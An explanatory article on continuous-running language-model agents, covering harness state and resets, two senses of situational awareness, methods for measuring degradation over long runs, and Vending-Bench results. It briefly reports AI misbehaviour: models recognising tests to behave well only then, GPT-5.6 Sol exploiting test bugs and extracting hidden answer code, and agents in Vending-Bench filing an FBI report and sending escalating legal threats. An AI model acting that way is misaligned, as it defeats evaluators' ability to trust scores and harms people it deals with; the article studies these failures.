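# Continuous operation and real-time situational awareness in large language models

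## What it means for a language model to run without stopping

A large language model is a program that continues text. It is trained on a large amount of writing and produces answers, computer code or instructions for other software by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Most people know such models from short exchanges of a question and a reply. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that its output can search a database, send a message or change a file. Agents also mostly work in short episodes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual pattern, in which an agent takes a task, calls its tools, returns a result and discards whatever it gathered.

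Some tasks do not fit into a single episode. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Salesforce that spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result while a person checked on it once a day. Anyone who leaves a system running like that will want to know whether it works as well on the tenth day as on the first, and whether its information about the world is still accurate. Both depend on what a running model keeps from one moment to the next, which is less than most people expect.

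### One token at a time

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets. In ordinary use they then stay as they are. Text enters the model as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a fragment of one. From the tokens so far, the weights yield a probability for every token that could follow. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the slightly longer text. With θ for the weights and x₁ … xₙ for the tokens already present, each draw is

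xₙ₊₁ ~ p_θ( · | x₁, …, xₙ)

and a response of 500 tokens is 500 such draws. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, restricts the draw to the likeliest words, typically those that together make up 99 or 99.9 per cent of the probability, to keep out nonsense, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains. The randomness matters to anyone judging a long run. The same text can yield a good answer on one occasion and a poor one on the next, so a single bad response is weak evidence of decline.

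Running the model doesn't change its weights, so when the next request arrives, the model has only what that request contains. An agent seems to remember because of its harness, the ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and determines what text it receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each new request repeats the previous one in full and adds the latest tool result at the end, so the total amount of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI offers a way to avoid the resending, but Codex doesn't use it, partly to keep its requests "fully stateless". The servers can reuse calculations for text they have recently processed, which saves time and money but gives the model no information beyond what is in the text.

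A language model's context window is the text it can read at once. The window has a limit, counted in tokens, that covers both the input and the response. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls to answer one request and fill the window before it finishes.

### A night at the warehouse

Suppose a spare-parts distributor sets an agent to watch its warehouse's orders day and night, with no plan to switch it off. The agent can query the stock database, reserve goods, book trucks, write to the staff, and read messages from customers, carriers and suppliers. Its standing instructions are to ship each order by the promised date and to ask the night manager before spending more than a set amount.

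At 02:10 an order comes in for 40 pumps. The harness assembles a context from the instructions, the agent's notes, recent events and the new order, and calls the model. The model first reasons in plain text that the database lists 46 pumps, but that a note from the previous evening says the warehouse is holding ten for a hospital, which leaves 36. It then writes a tool call, which is structured text that the harness recognises as a request to do something, in this case to reserve the 36 pumps. The harness reserves them and appends the result to the context. One model response, together with the action it triggers, is a step. In further steps the agent asks the supplier about the missing four and writes in its notes that an answer is due. Each new event restarts the cycle of observing, reasoning, acting and recording, which may run several hundred times before morning.

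The input to the 02:10 call included the hospital's claim on ten pumps only because one line in a file recorded it. Without that line, a model with the same weights would very likely have promised them to someone else.

The agent can keep the information it carries forward in several places, and the conditions under which that information is lost differ from place to place. A session is a run in which conversation, memory and files carry over from one step or task to the next. A reset starts again with an empty context and none of the earlier session's state.

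| Where it sits | In the warehouse | If the harness empties the context but keeps the files | After a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Tonight's orders, tool results, reasoning | Lost | Lost |
| Summary of older context | A page standing in for last week's messages | Lost, unless the harness saved a copy | Lost |
| Notes and other files | Goods on hold, replies due | Kept | Lost |
| Log of every event | The full history of orders and actions | Kept | Lost to the new session |
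| The world outside | Reserved pumps, booked trucks, sent messages | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Summaries come from compaction, in which the harness replaces older text in the context with something shorter. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. Bolin writes that an early version replaced the text with a summary in ordinary prose. The current version's replacement includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, which an operator cannot simply open and read. Compaction can also discard information that later turns out to matter. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that guards against this by keeping the complete log outside the context, where the harness can retrieve any part of it. (Anthropic uses the word "session" only for this log.) If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and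 continues from the last event.

The Salesforce agent ran under a stricter rule: "Nothing may live only in a context." It worked in ticks. At each tick, a clock started a fresh model session, which read the state files, decided what to do, acted and wrote the state back. The software kept the session from ending until it had done the writing. Nijkamp and colleagues counted 211 ticks and 47 context resets over the ten days. Those resets emptied the context but left the files in place, so the agent never went through a full reset in the sense used in the table's last column. No weights changed, yet early experience altered later behaviour. After a worker session ended before the job it was watching and left a machine idle, a rule against ending early went into every later worker's instructions. This was a single campaign, which Nijkamp and colleagues call "an existence proof rather than a benchmark".

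Such cases suggest that "without stopping" describes the agent's state more than the computer. Ding and colleagues count an agent as always-on if its state persists, even if it wakes only once a day and reads its own notes. An agent that runs every second but wipes everything between requests does not qualify. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent much like the warehouse's that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, might wait two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and then waits three weeks for delivery. The agent runs only briefly between these waits, during which the supplier may raise the price or stop answering.

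### Weights do not wear out

The cycle can be written in three lines. Let s be the carried state, o whatever arrives from outside, c the context and a the model's response, each at step t. The harness supplies two functions, h to build the context and u to update the state:

cₜ = h(sₜ, oₜ)

aₜ ~ p_θ( · | cₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

The weights θ have no subscript t because they stay fixed while the model runs. The same context therefore gives the same probabilities at step 100,000 as at step 1. If the warehouse agent does worse in March than it did in January, and the software around it is the same, the cause must be a change in the state it carries or in the world.

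A reset helps to tell these apart because it returns the carried state to its starting point. If a freshly started agent handles tonight's orders well, the likely cause is the state the old agent was carrying. If the fresh agent struggles too, the cause may be a new carrier, a renamed field in the database or harder orders. The test is useful but not conclusive, because a reset discards good state along with bad, and a fresh agent may fail only because it lacks the note about the hospital. A reset also doesn't undo the old agent's actions. If the old agent booked the same truck twice, the new one still has to deal with the double booking.

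The condition about the surrounding software deserves more attention than it usually gets, because engineers change harnesses and servers while agents are running. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed the harness of its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug in the harness, unrelated to the model's weights, made the clearing recur on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept acting with less and less record of why it had chosen its course, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

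An earlier fault was in the servers that run the model. In August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a different context length, affecting 16 per cent of that model's requests in the worst hour. Anthropic described the routing as "sticky", meaning that a conversation sent to the wrong server was likely to return there. To a user, this would have looked the same as a session getting worse with age, and starting a new session would have seemed to fix it if that session reached a healthy server. An operator should therefore rule out changes in the harness and the servers before attributing a problem to the run's history.

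The argument also fails for systems that change their weights as they work, for which θ would need its subscript. Ding and colleagues describe several such systems, including TMEM, which stores lessons from the current run in small add-on weights.

### Awareness of events and awareness of oneself

Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, wrote the first formal definition of situational awareness in 1988, and the idea spread through the study of pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators. *SoK* (2026), a study of how people respond to cyberattacks, quotes her definition in full. The definition has three levels: a person perceives the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehends what they mean, and projects their status into the near future.

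In the warehouse, perception means noticing at 03:00 that the carrier has cancelled the 06:00 truck. Comprehension means connecting the cancellation with the 31 orders due to leave on that truck. Projection means working out that those orders will be late unless the agent books another truck before 04:30. An agent may manage perception but fail at comprehension and projection, copying the cancellation into its notes and doing nothing about it.

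The levels also give a standard for the notes. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) applies them to the report one worker leaves for the next. A report that a door is locked should also say that the door blocks the current goal and that the recipient will soon need a particular key. If the report only lists facts, the recipient has to interpret them again. An agent whose context has just been emptied is in the same position, except that it wrote the notes itself.

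Critics have called Endsley's concept circular, because observers infer from an operator's wrong action that he lost awareness, and then explain the action by the loss of awareness. Measuring awareness separately from action avoids this. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), a study of people working with robots, describes an established technique that freezes the task, blanks the display and asks the operator what is happening and what will happen next. This technique has to be adapted for models, because a model without its context has only its weights, which contain nothing about tonight's trucks, whereas a pilot still has a picture of the situation in mind after the instruments go blank. A tester therefore has to freeze the agent with its context in place, and then measures what the model can get out of that text.

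AI safety research also uses "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) say a model has it if the model knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and knows that this information applies to itself. They call this last condition self-locating knowledge and illustrate it with Brad Pitt waking with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but does nothing because he does not know that he is Brad Pitt. A model might likewise know everything about how companies test language models without applying any of it to its current conversation. Safety researchers care about situational awareness because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test.

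*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels. They range from a system that can only identify itself as an AI to one that predicts its own behaviour and models the limits of its own reasoning. On this scale, a model can have some situational awareness even if it falls well short of Berglund and colleagues' definition.

The shared name causes confusion. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, defines situational awareness as the use of self-knowledge, but its tests for it include SA-Bench, which scores models on perception, comprehension and projection. *AI Awareness* (2025) likewise puts a model's ability to tell evaluation from deployment under the same heading as its ability to detect threats in its surroundings. A high score for "situational awareness" could mean that a model follows events well or that it can tell when someone is testing it, and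 whoever runs the model would need to respond quite differently in each case.

Neither sense, as used here, requires consciousness. Berglund and colleagues define theirs in terms of knowledge, and more formally in terms of behaviour that a tester could check. Endsley's levels can be put as questions with right and wrong answers. One can ask whether the warehouse agent has registered the cancelled truck without settling whether the agent is conscious.

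### Three questions that often run together

Over a long run, an agent has to keep its work sound, keep up with events and correctly identify its own circumstances, and it can fail at any one of these while managing the others. The warehouse agent might promise the same 36 pumps to two customers on a quiet night when nothing outside has changed. This is a failure of coherence, which means acting consistently with one's goal, earlier decisions and the recorded facts. The agent might instead keep perfect records and correctly decide to book another truck, but the booking goes through at 04:45, after the carrier's deadline. The problem then is latency, the time between an observation and the moment the resulting action takes effect. The agent might also mistake its circumstances. If the distributor copies it into a test system full of invented orders, it might treat them as real and write to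 an actual supplier.

Some facts belong to more than one of these questions, especially the date. Training ends months before a model goes into service, so the model has to get today's date from its context, along with much else about where it is running. Codex's harness inserts a message that gives the working directory and the command shell. Bolin explains that if the directory changes during a conversation, the harness adds a new message and keeps the old one, because editing earlier text would interfere with the reuse of calculations. After a month, a warehouse agent built the same way could have thirty dates in its context, each correct only on the day the harness wrote it.

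## How to measure whether a model gets worse as a run goes on

Degradation is a fall in quality caused by the length or content of the run, so a test for it has to keep the work equally hard as the run gets longer. Otherwise, harder orders could make the warehouse agent look as if it has degraded.

"Long" is ambiguous here. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes a task's horizon (the number of dependent steps it requires) from the amount of text a model can read at once and from whether a system keeps information between sessions. Each can change without the others. A harness can carry a 500-step task through a short context by summarising as it goes, and a model with a large context window may still start every session with no information from earlier ones. If a test changes all three at once and performance drops, the result doesn't show which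 change was responsible.

### Setting up the test

For the warehouse agent, a sound test would go like this.

1. Fix the tasks. The distributor picks 200 past orders whose correct handling it knows, and replays them against a copy of the stock database.
2. Vary one thing. To study horizon, the tester builds tasks from one kind of step and changes only how many steps there are. To study carried history, the tester gives the agent the same order after 0, 100 and 500 earlier ones.
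3. Shuffle the orders between runs, so that each comes early in some runs and late in others.
4. Repeat every condition many times, restoring the database as well as the agent before each run.
5. Score each step as well as the final outcome.

A tester also needs to record what stayed fixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists the minimum: the task, the trial, the software versions, the budget, the number of steps the agent took, how the run ended, and the harness configuration, which includes the prompts, tools, memory and rules for involving a person.

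Scoring each step matters more as runs get longer. Chen and colleagues observe in their survey that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as the number of steps grows. At 500 steps nearly every run may fail, and a failed run scores zero whether the mistake came at step 3 or step 480.

### What a constant error rate predicts

Let r be per-step reliability, the probability that an agent does one step correctly given that the earlier ones were correct. If r is the same at every step and any error ruins the task, a task with a horizon of H steps succeeds with probability

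success = r^H

If an agent completes each step independently with probability r, its chance of completing all H steps is r^H. With r = 0.99, that is 0.92 for 8 steps and 0.37 for 100. Success falls by more than half even though the agent is as good at its hundredth step as at its first. The formula is therefore the null model, the result to expect if nothing deteriorates. Lower success on longer tasks is evidence of degradation only if it falls below r^H.

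A quick check is whether doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, as it would under the null model. A rate of 0.92 at 8 steps would then become 0.85 at 16. The table shows three imaginary agents with the same success rate at 8 steps.

| Error rate per step | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls during the task | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Stays at 1 per cent | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
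| Rises during the task | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.16 |

A constant error rate per step gives a straight line on a graph of the logarithm of the probability of success against the number of steps. If the error rate rises during the run, the line bends downwards, and if it falls, the line flattens.

A line may flatten because the agent is getting more reliable, perhaps because it has become familiar with the database, or because the tasks differ in how well the agent handles them. In the second case, the tasks it handles badly fail early, leaving those it was always going to handle well. The average error rate among the remaining tasks then falls even though the agent hasn't improved.

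Step scores help to separate these cases if the tester computes the hazard. The hazard at step 50 is the share of runs that first go wrong at that step, among those that reached it without an error. Plain accuracy at step 50 also counts runs that went wrong at step 10 and have worked from a false stock figure ever since. The null model assumes that errors are never repaired, so an agent that catches and corrects its mistakes will do better than r^H.

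### METR's time horizons and the half-life

The best-known curve of success against task length comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is the time a human expert needs to do it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve. With p for the probability of success and t for the human time, the original curve, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it, is

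log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

where α and β are numbers that METR estimates separately for each agent. The 50 per cent time horizon is the t at which p equals one half.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured horizon, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate, which is wide because METR's suite had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of them. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results, on a suite with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to The Information's account of the results, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a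 work week, and the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did less well on open-ended work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applying the trend to other work is even riskier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons inferred from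 a separate capability index with data on internal use at OpenAI and Google. The inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times longer at 80 per cent success. Because they were converted from the index and not measured by METR, the comparison is mainly a warning about extrapolation.

None of these numbers measures how long an agent can run. METR says this too, and adds that solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most of the warehouse agent's work is repetition of this kind. A one-week horizon is good evidence that a model can handle a difficult order, but not that its thousandth order will go as well as its first.

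Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, connected METR's curve to the null model. His paper *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) showed that METR's data fit reasonably well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. The 50 per cent horizon T is then a half-life, and the chance of success on a task that would take a human time t is 2^(−t/T). The rationale, in the version on the website of Forethought, a research organisation, is that a task consists of a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, the model predicts 80 per cent success on tasks of about three hours and 99 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes.

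Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had added a second parameter, k, to the curve:

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

A k of 1 gives the constant half-life, and a k below 1 means that the failure rate falls as tasks lengthen. Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. On a task four times as long as its 50 per cent horizon, an agent would succeed 6 per cent of the time with k = 1 and 20 per cent with k = 0.6. A person with the same horizon would succeed 31 per cent of the time. On short tasks, a k of 0.6 predicts less success than the constant half-life does, and the agent with the ten-hour horizon would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about half a minute. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's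 and gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long. This difference led Ord to call horizons at that level deeply uncertain, although they are the ones that matter for leaving an agent alone all night.

METR compares results across different tasks rather than counting one agent's errors through a run, and the longer tasks may be harder in other ways. A k of 0.6 therefore doesn't prove that agents become more reliable while they work. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, and explains the data about as well without an error rate per minute. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though it rises steadily elsewhere. Minutes of human work are therefore a poor substitute for the count of equal steps that a test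 for degradation needs.

### Mittal's experiment

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, used one. The study, from September 2026, tested nine models and analysed 10,664 trajectories, a trajectory being the record of one run. Six of the models were open, with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, and three were commercial systems. There were four families of artificial task, each with a simulator that knew the right answer:

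- Ledger: keep several account balances through a sequence of operations.
- Refchain: follow one variable through a series of assignments, with distractions.
- Cipher: apply a list of edits to a short string, in order.
- ToolQA: find the end of a hidden chain by inspecting one node at a time, where each inspection reveals only the next node.

For the first three families, Mittal also varied how the model received the history. In the natural regime, the model received one instruction per turn, with the whole conversation in context. The compressed regime kept the same number of turns but gave the model only a recent window of the conversation and a summary of the state carried forward. The padded regime put all the instructions in a single prompt.

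Mittal then compared curves for success against horizon in each of the 36 pairs of model and task family, using a standard score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The geometric curve, r^H, scored best in 28 pairs. In the other eight, success stayed nearly perfect up to some horizon and then dropped sharply.

ToolQA, the only family in which the agents chose their own tool calls, gave the most dramatic results. The table shows the percentage of successful trials, with the models ordered by success at eight steps.

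| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 93 | 67 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 7 | 13 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 73 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

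Seven of the nine models were perfect at two steps (Mittal's text says eight were at or near the ceiling), and by sixteen steps none succeeded more than a third of the time. A constant error rate can't account for all of this. By the squaring rule, Qwen2.5-72B should have gone from 87 per cent at eight steps to about 76 per cent at sixteen, but it fell to 13 per cent. Either its later steps were less reliable, or something broke once the chain passed a certain length. Every entry in the table is a rounded multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests fifteen trials per cell. With so few trials, small differences such as the apparent recovery of Qwen2.5-7B could be chance.

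For each of the three regimes, Mittal reports a slope, which is the change in the log-odds of success each time the horizon doubles. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The slope was −0.44 in the natural regime, −0.69 in the compressed one and −0.40 in the padded one, so each doubling cut the odds by about 36, 50 and 33 per cent respectively. The compressed slope was clearly steeper than the natural one (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶). The padded slope was statistically indistinguishable from the natural one, although padded runs started from a lower level.

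Mittal concludes from this that the number of steps causes the decay and the length of the context does not. The slopes support a weaker claim, that cutting the history as the compressed regime did made the decay worse. In the natural and padded regimes, the text grew with the number of steps, so neither regime separates the two effects. The compressed regime limited the text but also removed the model's record of its earlier work, and losing that record could have hurt enough to hide any benefit of a shorter context.

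Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long trajectories to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard, which it may be. But in Ledger, a single wrong balance can make later answers wrong even if the model handles every later operation perfectly, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. To show whether the hazard rises, Mittal would have to report how often a first error occurs at each step among the runs still free of errors.

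The study also has narrower limits. The tasks are synthetic, and the budget for ToolQA ran out before the longest horizon. The models are mostly small and old, with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku dating from 2024. A model that completes a week of software work gets through far more than sixteen dependent steps. The experiment is useful as a demonstration of method, but it doesn't show how frontier models perform.

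### A projection that does not follow from its average

Mittal then uses the mean per-step reliability (r) of 0.61 to project agents' success rates on longer work, deriving 0.42 at 8 steps, 0.36 at 15, 0.33 at 20, 0.30 at 30 and 0.24 at 100. But with r = 0.61, the formula gives about 0.02 at 8 steps and effectively zero at 100. No single value of r would produce Mittal's figures, because 0.42 at 8 steps requires an r of about 0.90 and 0.24 at 100 steps requires about 0.986.

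Pooling unlike cases could produce such a gap. Suppose half the cases have r = 0.99 and the other half r = 0.2, so that the mean is 0.595, close to Mittal's. At 8 steps the first half succeeds 92 per cent of the time and the second half almost never, so the average success rate is 0.46. It falls to 0.37 at 30 steps and 0.18 at 100. These rates are far higher than those obtained by raising the mean r to the same powers, and they decline slowly because the cases with low r have already failed and the rest seldom do. Mittal's sample varies this widely, from a model that failed every ToolQA trial to models that were perfect at four steps.

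The slopes support the same conclusion. If success follows r^H for a single r, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success by r^H / (1 + r^H), which is always below one half. In the natural regime, each doubling left the odds at about 64 per cent of their previous value, so the decline is too gentle for any single r. A mixture of good and bad cases would explain this, but so would a fault that affects some runs regardless of length, such as output that the harness can't parse.

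Pooling is still an unconfirmed explanation. Mittal says the trajectories and analysis scripts are public and names a GitHub repository, but a search did not find it. The projected figures are a poor basis for planning until someone can rerun the calculation. An operator should estimate r separately for each kind of task and raise each value to its own power before averaging.

### Average success and success every time

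The same problem arises when a tester repeats a task. Of two agents with an average success rate of 50 per cent, one might always solve half its tasks and never solve the other half, while the other might have an even chance on each task. Over eight attempts per task, the first agent would succeed every time on half the tasks, and the second on fewer than one in 200. Real agents fall in between. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

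Researchers use two measures for this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. If a task has n runs, of which c succeed, then *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the estimates

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in eight runs, pass@2 is 0.96 and pass^2 is 0.54. These estimates are valid only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If the first trial reserves 36 pumps and nobody releases them, the second trial is a different task.

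Raising a model's average pass rate to the power k gives a quick estimate of how often it will pass a task on all k attempts, but as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes, this works only if the runs are independent. Across a set of tasks, the estimate can be badly wrong. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69 per cent of single attempts. That gives an estimate of 5 per cent for passing all eight attempts, but it did so on 44 per cent of tasks. Models with similar averages can also differ widely in consistency. Two weaker models, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 29 and 28 per cent, but Kimi passed 0 per cent of tasks on all eight attempts and Gemini passed 18 per cent.

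*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a similar spread on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by share of attempts that succeeded, at 58 per cent, but second by share of tasks completed on all 20 attempts, at 47 per cent. Kimi K3 solved 94 per cent of the tasks at least once but only 18 per cent every time. A developer who can check all 20 attempts and keep the best might be content with Kimi K3. The warehouse ships whatever the agent decides on its first attempt each night, so its operator should care about the share of tasks a model completes every time.

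Every attempt counted in an all-runs figure starts fresh, so a low figure isn't a sign of degradation, but it does provide a baseline. If fresh sessions handle each of eight orders correctly 95 per cent of the time, a session that takes all eight in a row should get every one right about 66 per cent of the time. If the real figure is 40 per cent, something about doing them in one session is lowering accuracy.

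### Mistakes that imitate decay or hide it

Tests most often show false degradation because their later tasks are harder. For example, a test script might begin with routine orders and end with returns, disputes and damaged goods. Accuracy would fall towards the end, but a fresh agent would also do worse on those tasks. Putting the harder tasks first can hide real degradation. Shuffling the tasks addresses both problems, but only when the tasks can be done in any order. If a late task depends on earlier events, the tester should also run it in a fresh session that receives all the facts it needs.

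Another common mistake is to run each model only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only the average success rate, too often from a single run, and rarely say how many runs they used. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60 per cent throughout, and a tester gives it 50 early tasks and 50 late ones. Chance alone will often produce a gap of ten percentage points between the two halves. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that an average alone doesn't show how precise the measurement is. More runs help most when the tester groups the results by task, because repeated attempts at one task tend to have similar results, so twenty of them provide less information than one attempt at each of twenty different tasks.

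The hardest fault to correct is a score that mixes skill with coherence. In Vending-Bench, a simulated business, the score is money, and an agent can lose money by setting bad prices or by forgetting what it has already ordered. Only the second is a failure of coherence. The warehouse test could count contradictions separately, such as goods promised twice, trucks booked twice, or instructions followed on Monday and ignored on Friday. Some checks must also happen by a deadline. For example, the agent must ask the night manager before it spends the money, so asking the next morning is too late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes reporting the share of required checks that ran on time, broken down by type so that many easy checks don't hide a hard one that never ran.

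Scores can also reward the wrong behaviour. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The resulting time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. In a long run, if an agent discovers at step 40 how to satisfy the checker and stops doing the work, its score could be mistaken for evidence of endurance.

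## What happened when models were left running for weeks or months

Most of the long runs that companies have published are demonstrations. They lack the shuffled tasks and fresh-session comparisons needed to isolate degradation, and in several the operators changed the model or its tools partway through. They are still the most direct evidence of what a model does after a long time on one job. Some simulate the passage of time, so a month may take an hour or two of computing, while others ran for actual weeks on physical premises.

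### The first Vending-Bench

In February 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, published *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation of a deliberately easy job. The agent started with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. It had to email suppliers, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. The model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of history at each step, but it could save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. A typical run took five to ten hours of real time, so the months in these results are simulated.

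A run used about 25 million tokens, most of which must have been repeated history. The model wrote half of the 2,000 messages, and re-sending up to 30,000 tokens of history with each of those thousand calls would account for nearly the whole total.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task and $335 for GPT-4o. But Sonnet sold nothing in one of its five runs, and every model, on average, stopped selling before its runs ended.

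The failures usually began with a small mistake about time. On the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, the agent acted as though the goods had arrived and told a second agent, which stood in for a physical worker, to stock the machine. The goods were due later that day, so the second agent reported an error, which waiting a few hours would have resolved. In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model instead declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. As the harness kept sending a routine prompt to continue, the model replied that the business was dead, and eventually that its existence was metaphysically impossible.

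Other models also derailed. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini stopped making tool calls and instead described them in prose for about 1,300 messages. Backlund and Petersson call such episodes "meltdowns" and found that agents rarely recovered from them. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered once. After hundreds of messages without useful work, it began writing a story about a despairing agent, in which the agent noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. The model then restocked the machine and made some sales.

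Backlund and Petersson also examined whether models stopped selling because their context was full. For nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the history reached the 30,000-token limit. The correlation was 0.167, and Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context had stopped growing. However, the correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not reach the limit until day 111. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.81. Even a correlation of 0.81 would be weak evidence that full contexts stop sales, because a model that spends many messages on each simulated day will both fill its context and exhaust its 2,000 messages in fewer days.

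Changing the harness's token limit directly gives better evidence. GPT-4o mini's performance still declined when the harness passed it only 10,000 tokens, and it did worse with longer histories than with shorter ones. A growing context is therefore not the whole explanation. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a model's own context window fills, because these models had windows of 100,000 to 2 million tokens and the harness always passed them far fewer.

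### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the vending machine and the $500 but extends the run to a simulated year, which takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The business is also harder to run, because suppliers may quote unreasonable prices, deliver late or close down, and unhappy customers demand refunds. To compensate, the benchmark gives the agent better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end.

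The table combines the leaderboard as of late September 2026 with three results that Andon Labs added in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and two lower scores from the same post.

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
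| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

Each average comes from five or six runs, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, but the leaderboard lists an uncertainty of more than $2,000 for Opus 5 alone.

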